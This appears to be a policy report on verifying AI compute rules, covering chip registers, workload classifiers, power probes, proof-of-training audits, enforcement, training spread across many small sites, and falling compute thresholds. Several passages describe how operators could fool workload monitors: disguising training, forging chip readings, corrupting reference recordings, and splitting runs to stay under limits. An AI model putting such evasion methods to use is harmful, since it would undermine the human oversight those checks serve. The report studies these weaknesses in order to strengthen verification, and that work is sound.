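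Another critic, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, finds the Act too lenient. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, she objects to the word "periodic" in the audit provision because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips out beforehand or borrow some to fill the gaps. She argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The Act's text does not rule that out, so Commerce could require surprise visits when it writes the rules. She also thinks the deadlines are too long. According to BillTrack50, the original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirements, half as long as the June version.

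The Act also wouldn't disable diverted chips, only locate them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require operators of advanced chips to have a licence and each chip to verify the licence before connecting. That would make a stolen chip much less useful. But the licensing authority could also switch off a lawful customer's chips, so its power would need the same safeguards as a power to order cloud companies to cut customers off. The law would also make the Chinese officials' fears much more reasonable.

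### A million accelerators and a million gaming cards

A million H100s would fill about 125,000 servers. At 10,000 chips per site, they would occupy 100 sites, and two teams that each inspected one site a week could visit them all within a year. If 1% of the chips do not respond to a location check, that is 10,000 chips in total but an average of 100 per site, where staff can show an inspector which ones have broken. If a tenth of the chips change owners in a year, most will probably do so in batches of hundreds or thousands, with contracts and customs papers.

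Card makers shipped a million gaming cards about every eight days in 2025. Those million cards are in perhaps a million homes, where people switch their computers off at night and when they go on holiday, so a missing reply would not be suspicious. If a tenth of the cards were resold, there would be up to 100,000 private sales, many between strangers who met online and kept no receipt.

The cost per chip would also be harder to justify for gaming cards. If keeping one entry up to date cost $10 a year, that would be 0.03% of the price of an H100 but nearly 2% of the price of a $599 card.

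Leaving gaming cards off the register creates a gap. Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle whether such cards could be used to break an agreement. Somebody who bought 3,000 fast gaming cards from ordinary dealers would have the computing power of about 1,000 H100s without appearing in any chip record. A rule on sites could cover that cluster, but the regulator would have to find it first. At 450 watts per card, it would draw about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large hotel might.

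## Checking what a declared data centre is used for

A regulator may know where a data centre is, who owns it and how many chips it has without knowing what the chips are doing. The same hardware can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Possible checks range from reading bills to putting a meter in every chip.

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, in a country where training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP requires a licence. The operator has no licence. It declares that over the next 90 days it will use 80% of its chip-hours for inference and 20% for training. At 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s:

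- the site has 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours;
- the declared training takes 43 million of them and reaches about 6 × 10^25 FLOP;
- a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million.

The declared plan is legal. To break the rule, the operator would have to add about 26 million chip-hours to its training run and report them as inference. That is 15% of the declared inference, or about 12,000 chips running continuously.

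### Bills and power meters

Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter a cloud provider's billing records. At the example site, the records show only that a breach was possible, since 216 million chip-hours are enough for about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The records are more useful for ruling out small customers. A customer who rented 10,000 of the chips for the whole period used under 22 million chip-hours, too few for an illegal run at the assumed efficiency. A company that runs its own models on its own chips has no billing records, so the regulator would have to rely on the company's internal schedules.

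A power meter doesn't depend on the operator's records, but its reading doesn't show what work the chips are doing. Samar Ansari adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. A meter for the whole site can also miss a large switch to training. If a chip used 20% more power for training than for inference, moving 12,000 chips to training would raise the site's demand by only about 2.4%, which a busy week for the inference service could also do.

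Network traffic gives limited evidence of what a data centre is used for. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the internet, whereas a customer service system receives questions and sends answers all day.

### Recognising training by its side effects

Workload classification means inferring the type of job from signs such as power draw and memory use, without reading the code or data. The most commonly cited figure is 95% accuracy, from classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a record of over 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Ansari describes this as accuracy in identifying AI training, while Heim and colleagues describe it more narrowly as accuracy in telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs. They also warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each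 error means reporting a customer to a regulator.

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against operators who try to fool them. Three studies have since done so.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, and over five rounds they disguised training and then improved the classifier to catch the disguises. Its overall accuracy was 98.2%, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. It caught every disguise it had learned from, but detection fell to between 43% and 87% against new disguises by someone who had studied the classifier. When training ran on several chips at once, which is how developers train frontier models,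 the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, even with unfamiliar disguises.

Even a 43% detection rate might be enough at the example site, because the breach is so large. If false flags were random, about 2,400 of the 80,000 inference chips would be falsely flagged at any moment. With 12,000 of those chips secretly training, the total number flagged would rise to about 7,200. But false flags probably wouldn't be random, since one unusual but legal service could trigger thousands at once. The regulator would therefore first have to learn what is normal for the site.

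These results hold only if nobody can forge the readings. A cloud provider checking a tenant can collect the readings itself, but an operator that owns the hardware also controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that checking such an operator requires tamper-resistant hardware.

Inspectors could avoid this problem with their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, across 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Training is recognisable mainly by the distinct power pattern produced when the chip updates the model's weights. They also tried four disguises, testing each one on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught three of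 the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the weight update raised this last figure to at least 98%.

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. At the example site, the operator would then need 36 to 85 million hidden chip-hours instead of 26 million, which is up to half of its declared inference. The real loss might be smaller, because some of that time went on inference run as cover, which an operator with real customers could sell.

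In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method in which the inspector records the supply current of the operator's chip during permitted work and flags anything different. The inspector therefore doesn't need to anticipate how hidden training might be disguised. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips or respond only when many chips trigger alarms at once.

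The reference recording is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as acceptable and later miss it without any sign of a fault. Kimpson found that running known training as a test exposes some bad recordings, but not all.

### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can count chips, compare the cabling with the declaration, read the site's job schedules and interview staff. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Like chip audits, visits should be unannounced, or the operator could pause an illegal run.

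Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. One method they consider especially promising is to limit how much data passes between chips. The operator would divide its inference chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers but not the corrections that chips exchange during training.

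The example site would have 625 such groups. Suppose each produces 100,000 pieces of words per second, at four bytes each, and its outside link can carry only that much. At that speed, sending the 140 gigabytes of corrections from one training step of a 70-billion-weight model would take:

140 × 10^9 ÷ (4 × 10^5) = 350,000 seconds ≈ 4 days

A training run needs many thousands of steps, so the groups could not usefully train together by the normal method. One group working alone for 90 days would reach about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the limit. Inspectors would have to check cables and network equipment but would not need to read code. The operator could no longer switch chips to training at night, when fewer customers are online. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken the check.

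### Re-running samples of declared work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check training claims in detail:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file but nobody can turn back into the file.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals.
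3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer for the transcript that accounts for each saved hash.
4. The developer and the inspectors re-run parts of the transcript on computers that both sides trust, and check that training would have produced those weights.

A small sample is enough to find a large breach. If 12,000 of the 80,000 inference chips were secretly training, 30 random chips would include at least one of them with a probability of 99%:

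1 − (1 − 0.15)^30 ≈ 0.99

Moving the hidden run from chip to chip would only leave traces on more of them.

Re-running 1% of the declared training would take about 430,000 chip-hours, or 18 days on 1,000 H100s. One trusted cluster of that size could check five such sites each quarter. But Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such a cluster would be hard to set up between rival states, because each would fear that the other had tampered with it. Researchers have also not yet shown that a dishonest developer can't fake a convincing transcript, and many chips already in use lack the security features that Shavit's first step needs.

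That proposal covers training, but the operator in the example could be lying about inference. Two papers suggest ways to check both. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator later has to show that its declared work matches that traffic. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that re-runs small parts of training or inference in a sealed-off area of a processor and compares the results with hashes recorded earlier. An operator that had used its inference chips for training would have too few real answers to account for the chips' running time. However, somebody has to keep a customer's question in order to re-run it, which reduces the customer's privacy even if no inspector reads the question.

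### Meters in the chip

A meter inside the chip could count operations without relying on the operator's records. Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters already in the H100, but it is also the easiest to tamper with. The second would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. The third would put a separate guard processor beside the chip in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves.

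A simple counter would not resolve the example, because it measures how much the chips calculated, not what the calculations were for. The guard processor might, since it could record which data and weights the chips used. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chips down.

Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the meters would become common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

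### Costs, secrets and readiness

Ansari leaves out costs, so the figures below are illustrative. They are based on assumed prices of $2,000 for an inspector's day, $1,000 for a probe and its recorder, and $2 for an H100-hour.

| Check | Cost at the example site | What it could expose | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | A few inspector-days | Size and timing of big training runs | Deployable now |
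| Site power meter | Very little; the meter exists | How busy the site is | Deployable now for rough estimates |
| Classification from chip readings | Storing about 300 GB a day | Types of work and when they run | Deployable now if the operator cooperates; otherwise near-term |
| Current probes on 1,000 chips | $1 million | Possibly the model's design | Not rated separately |
| Ten inspectors for two weeks | $200,000 | Site layout, equipment and job schedules | Deployable now |
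| Re-running 1% of training | $0.9 million a quarter | Data, methods and weights, if the trusted cluster leaks | Needs research |
| Meters in the chip | Unknown | Little from a counter; potentially everything from a guard processor | Needs research |

Even the three most expensive known items together come to about $2 million, compared with $3.1 billion for the site's chips.

The probe is a security risk because attackers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the design and weights of AI models, as Gargiulo and Kulp note. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the measurements, so a regulator could require a slower probe. That would probably expose less information, though they didn't test this.

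Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, using his own judgement of published work, and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Of the six he names as the core of treaty verification, four still need research: chip meters, proof of training, guard processors and hardware off-switches. Of the other two, inspections and controls on the chip supply chain, he rates only inspections as fully deployable. Domestic regulators can manage with billing records, customer identity checks and basic classification because they can punish a company that lies to them, but a country in a treaty has no such power over its rival.

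Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors for signals such as power. They expect operators to be able to get around these until research advances. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. These could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

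Combining layers of verification helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each had a 50% chance of finding a breach would together have about an 88% chance. But an operator that corrupts the inspectors' recordings may also coach its staff before interviews, so the real figure would be lower.

### Why the same checks don't work for thousands of small sites

If a million chips were split among ten sites of 100,000 each, and ten inspectors spent two working weeks at each site, inspecting every site once a year would take 1,000 inspector-days, or about five people working full time. If the same chips were split among 10,000 sites of 100 each, even a one-day annual visit by two inspectors to each site would take 20,000 inspector-days, or about 100 people.

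Sampling is even less efficient at small sites. To have a 99% chance of finding the same proportion of chips used to cheat at every site, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips in total across the ten large sites, but about 24 at each small site, or 240,000 in total.

Small sites also do more varied work for their size. A big inference service runs the same few models on thousands of identical chips, so inspectors can use one reference recording for many chips. A university with 100 chips may have dozens of projects that mix training, inference and weather modelling, and next month's projects will be different. The university could not honestly promise that 80% of its work would be inference, and a monitor that flags anything unfamiliar would raise alarms constantly.

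### What happens after a breach

A provider or regulator can respond in stages. Heim and colleagues suggest reducing the number of chips the customer can use or imposing a fine, as steps short of stopping the job or closing the account. The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. A flag from a classifier justifies questions or an inspection, but a shutdown should require something closer to proof, such as a saved hash that no transcript explains.

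Fines have to be large to deter cheating. The 26 million hidden chip-hours in the example would cost about $52 million to rent, and the operator presumably expects the model to be worth at least that much. If the operator has a 50% chance of getting caught, cheating would still be profitable on average with a fine below about $105 million. The EU AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

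Cutting power to the whole site would stop lawful inference too, and would cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Inspectors could instead disconnect the fast links between groups of chips, which would stop large-scale training but let most of the inference continue.

Remote off-switches would allow enforcement without a visit. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Off-switches still need more research, and he thinks many countries would refuse to let a foreign government control them. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone uses a switch might help, but nobody has worked out the details. Without off-switches, a treaty body would depend on member states to act, for instance by refusing to sell more chips to the offender.

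Sanctioning a site cannot undo training that has already finished. A regulator could order the company to delete the model, but copies might survive. Checks therefore have to be frequent as well as accurate. A quarterly inspection might find the training run in the example only after it had finished, whereas a monthly one could stop it about a third of the way through.

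## Guarding against training spread over many small sites

Inspectors can check declared data centres, but they don't inspect sites that are too small to need declaring. If a developer could train one model across hundreds of these small sites, it could build an illegal model without any site breaking the rules. This used to be impractical for large models because the chips had to exchange updates too often, but since 2023 researchers have published training methods that need far less communication.

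### How distant groups of chips can train one model

In ordinary training, the chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and training it took about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per weight, sent and then received, one update would take:

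2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

The whole run would take about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") is a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each group of chips keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps, up to 500 in their experiments. The groups then average the changes in their weights and start the next round from the same updated model.

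Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.50 and ends it at 0.44 in one group and 0.48 in another. It has fallen by 0.04 on average, so simple averaging would set it to 0.46. DiLoCo instead adds momentum to the average change, which moves the weight further if earlier rounds moved it the same way. This produces much better models than simple averaging, according to Google's paper *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

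With 500 steps between exchanges, the groups send about a 500th as much data. For a model with 70 billion weights, the 19-minute transfer over a one-gigabit connection would happen once every 500 steps instead of at every step. Developers can shrink the messages further by rounding the numbers to 8 or 4 bits or by sending only the largest changes.

A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while the chips keep working, so the connection carries a steady flow instead of occasional bursts. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, also lets the groups train without waiting for each other. A central program collects the changes that have arrived, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the updated model. If a group breaks down, the others carry on, and it can rejoin later.

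Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. Even that is 14 times the typical home upload speed, so this version suits data centres better than homes.

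Douillard also reports that the chips did useful work 88% of the time under frequent simulated hardware failures, compared with 58% for a system that can carry on with fewer chips. The paper gives a figure of 27% for conventional training that can't carry on with fewer chips, but that comparison is less fair.

Splitting training among separate groups of machines can make the model worse. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which going from one group to eight hurt the model as much as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality. Google found almost no loss of quality with eight groups, but it compared quality only for models of up to 9 billion weights.

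These methods also weaken the proposal to put slow links between groups of inference chips. In the earlier example, sending the corrections from one training step took about four days. If the groups sent corrections only once every 500 steps, the average would fall to about 12 minutes per step, or 3 minutes with 4-bit rounding. To prevent training, inspectors would have to set a much lower limit on traffic between groups, but the site's real customers need some of that traffic.

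### The largest runs so far

Robi Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) names Covenant-72B as the largest published training run based on DiLoCo. The table compares it, and an earlier run by the start-up Prime Intellect, with frontier models of about the same time. The figure for Grok 4 is derived from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which describes a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4's.

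| Internet run | Weights | Training FLOP | Frontier model | Its training FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Llama 3.1-405B, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 630 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | About 1,000 |

The ratio depends on which frontier model is used for comparison. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate of only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, about 140 times Covenant-72B's total. Frontier developers have presumably trained larger models since then.

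The chips that trained INTELLECT-1 were spread over several continents. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronising. Prime Intellect's next project, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 machines or groups of machines, but only to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score best. This is easier to spread out than the initial training because most of the work is writing the attempts, which each machine can do alone. The extra training may have achieved little, since INTELLECT-2 did worse in one set of tests than the model it started from.

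Training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that this will happen this decade, mainly because organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, simulates how proteins move. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly GPT-4's total. But it had about 280,000 graphics processors and millions of ordinary processors, and simulating proteins is very different from training a language model.

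### One company, many sites or many volunteers

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call training "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" if a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge. The size of the coordinated sites also matters to a regulator.

Large companies already link several big data centres to train a single model. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way. Companies do it mainly because few places can supply enough electricity for one huge site. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would add less than 1% to construction costs, and a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. This plan doesn't need DiLoCo, because the fibre is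 fast enough for the sites to synchronise at every step.

A regulator could hardly overlook these sites, since the smallest would draw 300 megawatts. But under a rule that assessed each site separately, the regulator would underestimate the size of the training run, and if the sites were in different countries, perhaps no regulator would see the total.

A company that spreads a training run over many small sites loses efficiency, so the regulator has reason to ask why. In one version, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring", a developer splits a run into smaller jobs and places them with different cloud companies. Banks use "structuring" to describe customers splitting deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Rahman's simulation suggests that splitting a run over many unregistered sites is feasible at moderate scale but its cost rises steeply towards the frontier. The simulation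 extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so it is least certain for the largest runs.

Regulators are poorly prepared for training spread over many small sites. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent way to check whether a developer split a run to avoid reporting it. Classifiers that recognise training also become less accurate when the work is spread across several cloud companies.

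Volunteers with home computers would be the hardest to regulate, but they are the furthest from training a frontier model. With DiLoCo, every participant has to hold the whole model. Covenant-72B's weights take up about 145 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly the combined memory of six RTX 4090 gaming cards, and training needs more memory on top of that. A home computer could take part only if the project split the model itself between participants.

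Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical barrier prevents training models over volunteer networks. The company has an interest in this claim because it builds such systems. But it has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights over a volunteer network, partly by compressing the data that passes between the model's layers by up to 100 times.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe a start-up's more radical design, in which each graphics card trains one section of the model on its own task and so needs only a few gigabytes of memory. So far the evidence comes from small text models, trained mostly on a single machine. In a simulated network, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time, which would be a problem if people switched their computers off at night.

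A volunteer network could also be hard to stop. If its participants coordinated directly with each other, a regulator would have no central server to disconnect and no company to fine. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that no training project had become fully decentralised, though some had stated this as a goal.

### Whether large sites will still matter

In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues that the whole idea of governing AI is mistaken. Mueller says AI applications are so varied, and so hard to distinguish from ordinary computing, that "AI governance" means nothing. Governing them would, in Mueller's view, require control over chips, networks, data, cloud services and software, which would harm free expression, competition and experimentation. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, Mueller calls AI a general function of distributed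 computing that has existed in primitive forms since the 1950s. Mueller uses "distributed computing" to mean the worldwide system of devices and networks, not a training run on several sites.

Mueller's objection is strong against rules on personal devices, where the same graphics card can run a game or train a model. It is much weaker against a rule on a building with 10,000 H100s, because the law can define that building by its chips and electricity use without settling what counts as AI. But if decentralised training let volunteers train frontier models at home, a government that wanted to control training would have to control ordinary computers and internet connections, much as Mueller says.

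Kryś and colleagues take the risks of decentralised training seriously, but they expect export controls and other limits on compute to keep working for the foreseeable future. One reason is that training still takes a great many chips, even though low-communication methods let developers use scattered ones. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralised projects discover, and they can better afford the fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

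Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. Hospitals or carmakers could help train a model without handing over private data, and community-owned models could reduce the power of a few companies. Kryś and colleagues don't say whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay far behind the frontier and society develops good enough defences.

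Developers' choices suggest that large sites have an advantage. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to its INTELLECT-2, on a central cluster. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because every long-distance link complicates the engineering and can fail. A central cluster can also run any training method invented later, including those that need more communication.

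This advantage protects regulation less than it seems to. A company that is free to choose will use a large site, but one that can't get permission might accept a much higher cost to train across small sites rather than not train at all. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects set a lower limit on the scale of models that rules on large data centres can affect. At present, that limit is far below the frontier.

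### Counting small sites together

The most direct safeguard is a common-control rule, which adds up all the chips one company controls. If the threshold were 1,000 H100s, the rule would cover a company with 16,000 H100s spread across 40 sites of 400 each, and the regulator could ask for a list of all 40 sites. To prevent easy evasion, the total should include chips the company rents and chips its subsidiaries own.

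A common-control rule would also cover some harmless owners. A group of 30 hospitals with 40 H100s each has 1,200 in total, even if the hospitals never run a job together. The regulator could reasonably ask this group only for a yearly inventory and keep the closer checks for sites that work on the same training run. It would also have to avoid counting rented chips twice, once in the owner's total and once in the tenant's.

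Adding up chips by owner doesn't work if the owners are front companies, so the regulator needs to check who ultimately owns them, as cloud companies would for large tenants. It also doesn't work for volunteers, who have no common owner. Most volunteer projects still have an organisation or a central server that coordinates the work, and the law could require that coordinator to report very large runs. If the reporting threshold were 10^25 FLOP, Covenant-72B would have been exempt because it used about a twentieth of that, so the requirement would not affect hobbyists or most open research.

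### Other ways to find a spread-out run

Rahman rates several other measures, though the ratings are one researcher's judgement. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do the researchers who proposed the 16-chip line.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
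| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends against the first two. A speed cap low enough to hinder distributed training would slow everyone's internet, and because most traffic is encrypted, a monitor can see only how much data moves and where it goes.

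A memory limit works because each site normally has to hold a full copy of the model. Scher and colleagues already include a memory limit in their 16-chip threshold, and Rahman estimates that such a limit raises the cost of secretly training a 10^25 FLOP model by about half. Rahman would count only the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, so studios with ordinary graphics cards would not reach the limit.

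For a national law with a limit of 1,000 H100s, the equivalent memory limit would be 80,000 gigabytes. About 570 of Nvidia's H200s have that much memory, although their combined computing speed is well below that of 1,000 H100s. Some companies that only run finished models would therefore have to register earlier than under a limit on speed alone.

Registering chips from the factory onward is especially useful against spread-out training, which wastes compute and so needs more chips. The regulator would also get a warning if many registered chips stopped responding to location checks at once. But Google's experiments show that one run can combine older and newer chips, so a developer could add unregistered old hardware to a registered fleet and exceed a training threshold without the regulator knowing.

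Financial records can expose purchases that are too large to hide easily. At the 2025 price, the 16,000 H100s in the example would cost about $500 million, and the company would also need 40 buildings and people to maintain them. Auditors could look for many orders just below a reporting limit, as banks already do with deposits. Honest companies would have to show the regulator some of their purchasing records, which could reveal their plans to competitors if leaked. A government that funds its own secret project can keep the records from auditors.

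Whistleblower programmes become more useful as the number of sites grows. One secure data centre might need only a small team, but hundreds of sites need many people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them might report the training run. Rahman cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. At those rates, a $600 million fine would earn the informant $60 million to $180 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman says had passed the Senate, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. Rewards of this size would attract false claims, so the regulator would need staff to check them before sending inspectors.

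Short-notice inspections can turn a tip into evidence, because the equipment at one site may reveal where the others are. But with a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, closing one site would not stop the training run, and the inspection would alert the operator. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting the suspected sites on the same day. That requires many inspectors and, if the sites are in several countries, permission from each government.

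## Moving the line as capable models need less compute

In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2, a model it had trained with about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. But Epoch AI rates V3.2 higher, at 146 compared with 126 for GPT-4, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between the amounts of compute used to train the two models, so it would cover the older, weaker model but not the newer one.

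Better algorithms and training data let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Better chips fit more computation into a smaller site, so a limit set in megawatts or number of chips allows more computation each year. Anyone who gets a trained model's weights can also copy and run it without repeating the training.

Better chips have the opposite effect on a limit set in operations per second. Computing power equal to 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million in 2025. If the price halved every two years, it would cost about $8 million in 2029. Many more universities and small companies would then cross the line, although their work might be no more dangerous than before. A fixed line can therefore miss some dangerous models while covering too many harmless owners.

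### How fast the required compute falls

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study. The threefold figure covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that teaches it to reason or follow instructions.

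A newer estimate is about six times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single capability score and assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

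e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50.

The highest of these estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen scores on a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a median of 16 times a year and a weighted average of about 60. The author forecast a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

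Those lines rest on very few models, and the estimated yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a single capability score ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Two models in Epoch AI's data show how such large estimates arise. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A DeepSeek model with almost the same score followed three months later and took 4.0 × 10^24, about an eighth as much. At that pace, the required compute would fall about 4,000-fold in a year. But nobody expects a similar drop every three months, so the gap mostly reflects differences in how the two companies worked.

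A critic who commented on MIRI's post suspected that two unusually inefficient models had produced the high figures. Removing both changed the figures from 16 and 60 to 16 and 44, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections still hold. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and models that reason at length shift some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the critic forecast that the compute needed would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year.

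Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers count. MIRI measures how quickly others can reach a known level of capability with less compute, including through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate to isolate the effect of better methods. Even figures that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one well-known threefold estimate is about the cost of running models, not training them.

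The catch-up rate matters more to a regulator, who needs to know when other developers will be able to build a dangerous model using compute below the line. Epoch AI estimates the overall rate at a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

The next table starts with a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to finish the run in 90 days at 40% of peak speed.

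| Fall per year | Estimate | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 times | 2024 study, pre-training | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 | 90 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 10^23 | 32 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^22 | 13 |
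| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1 |

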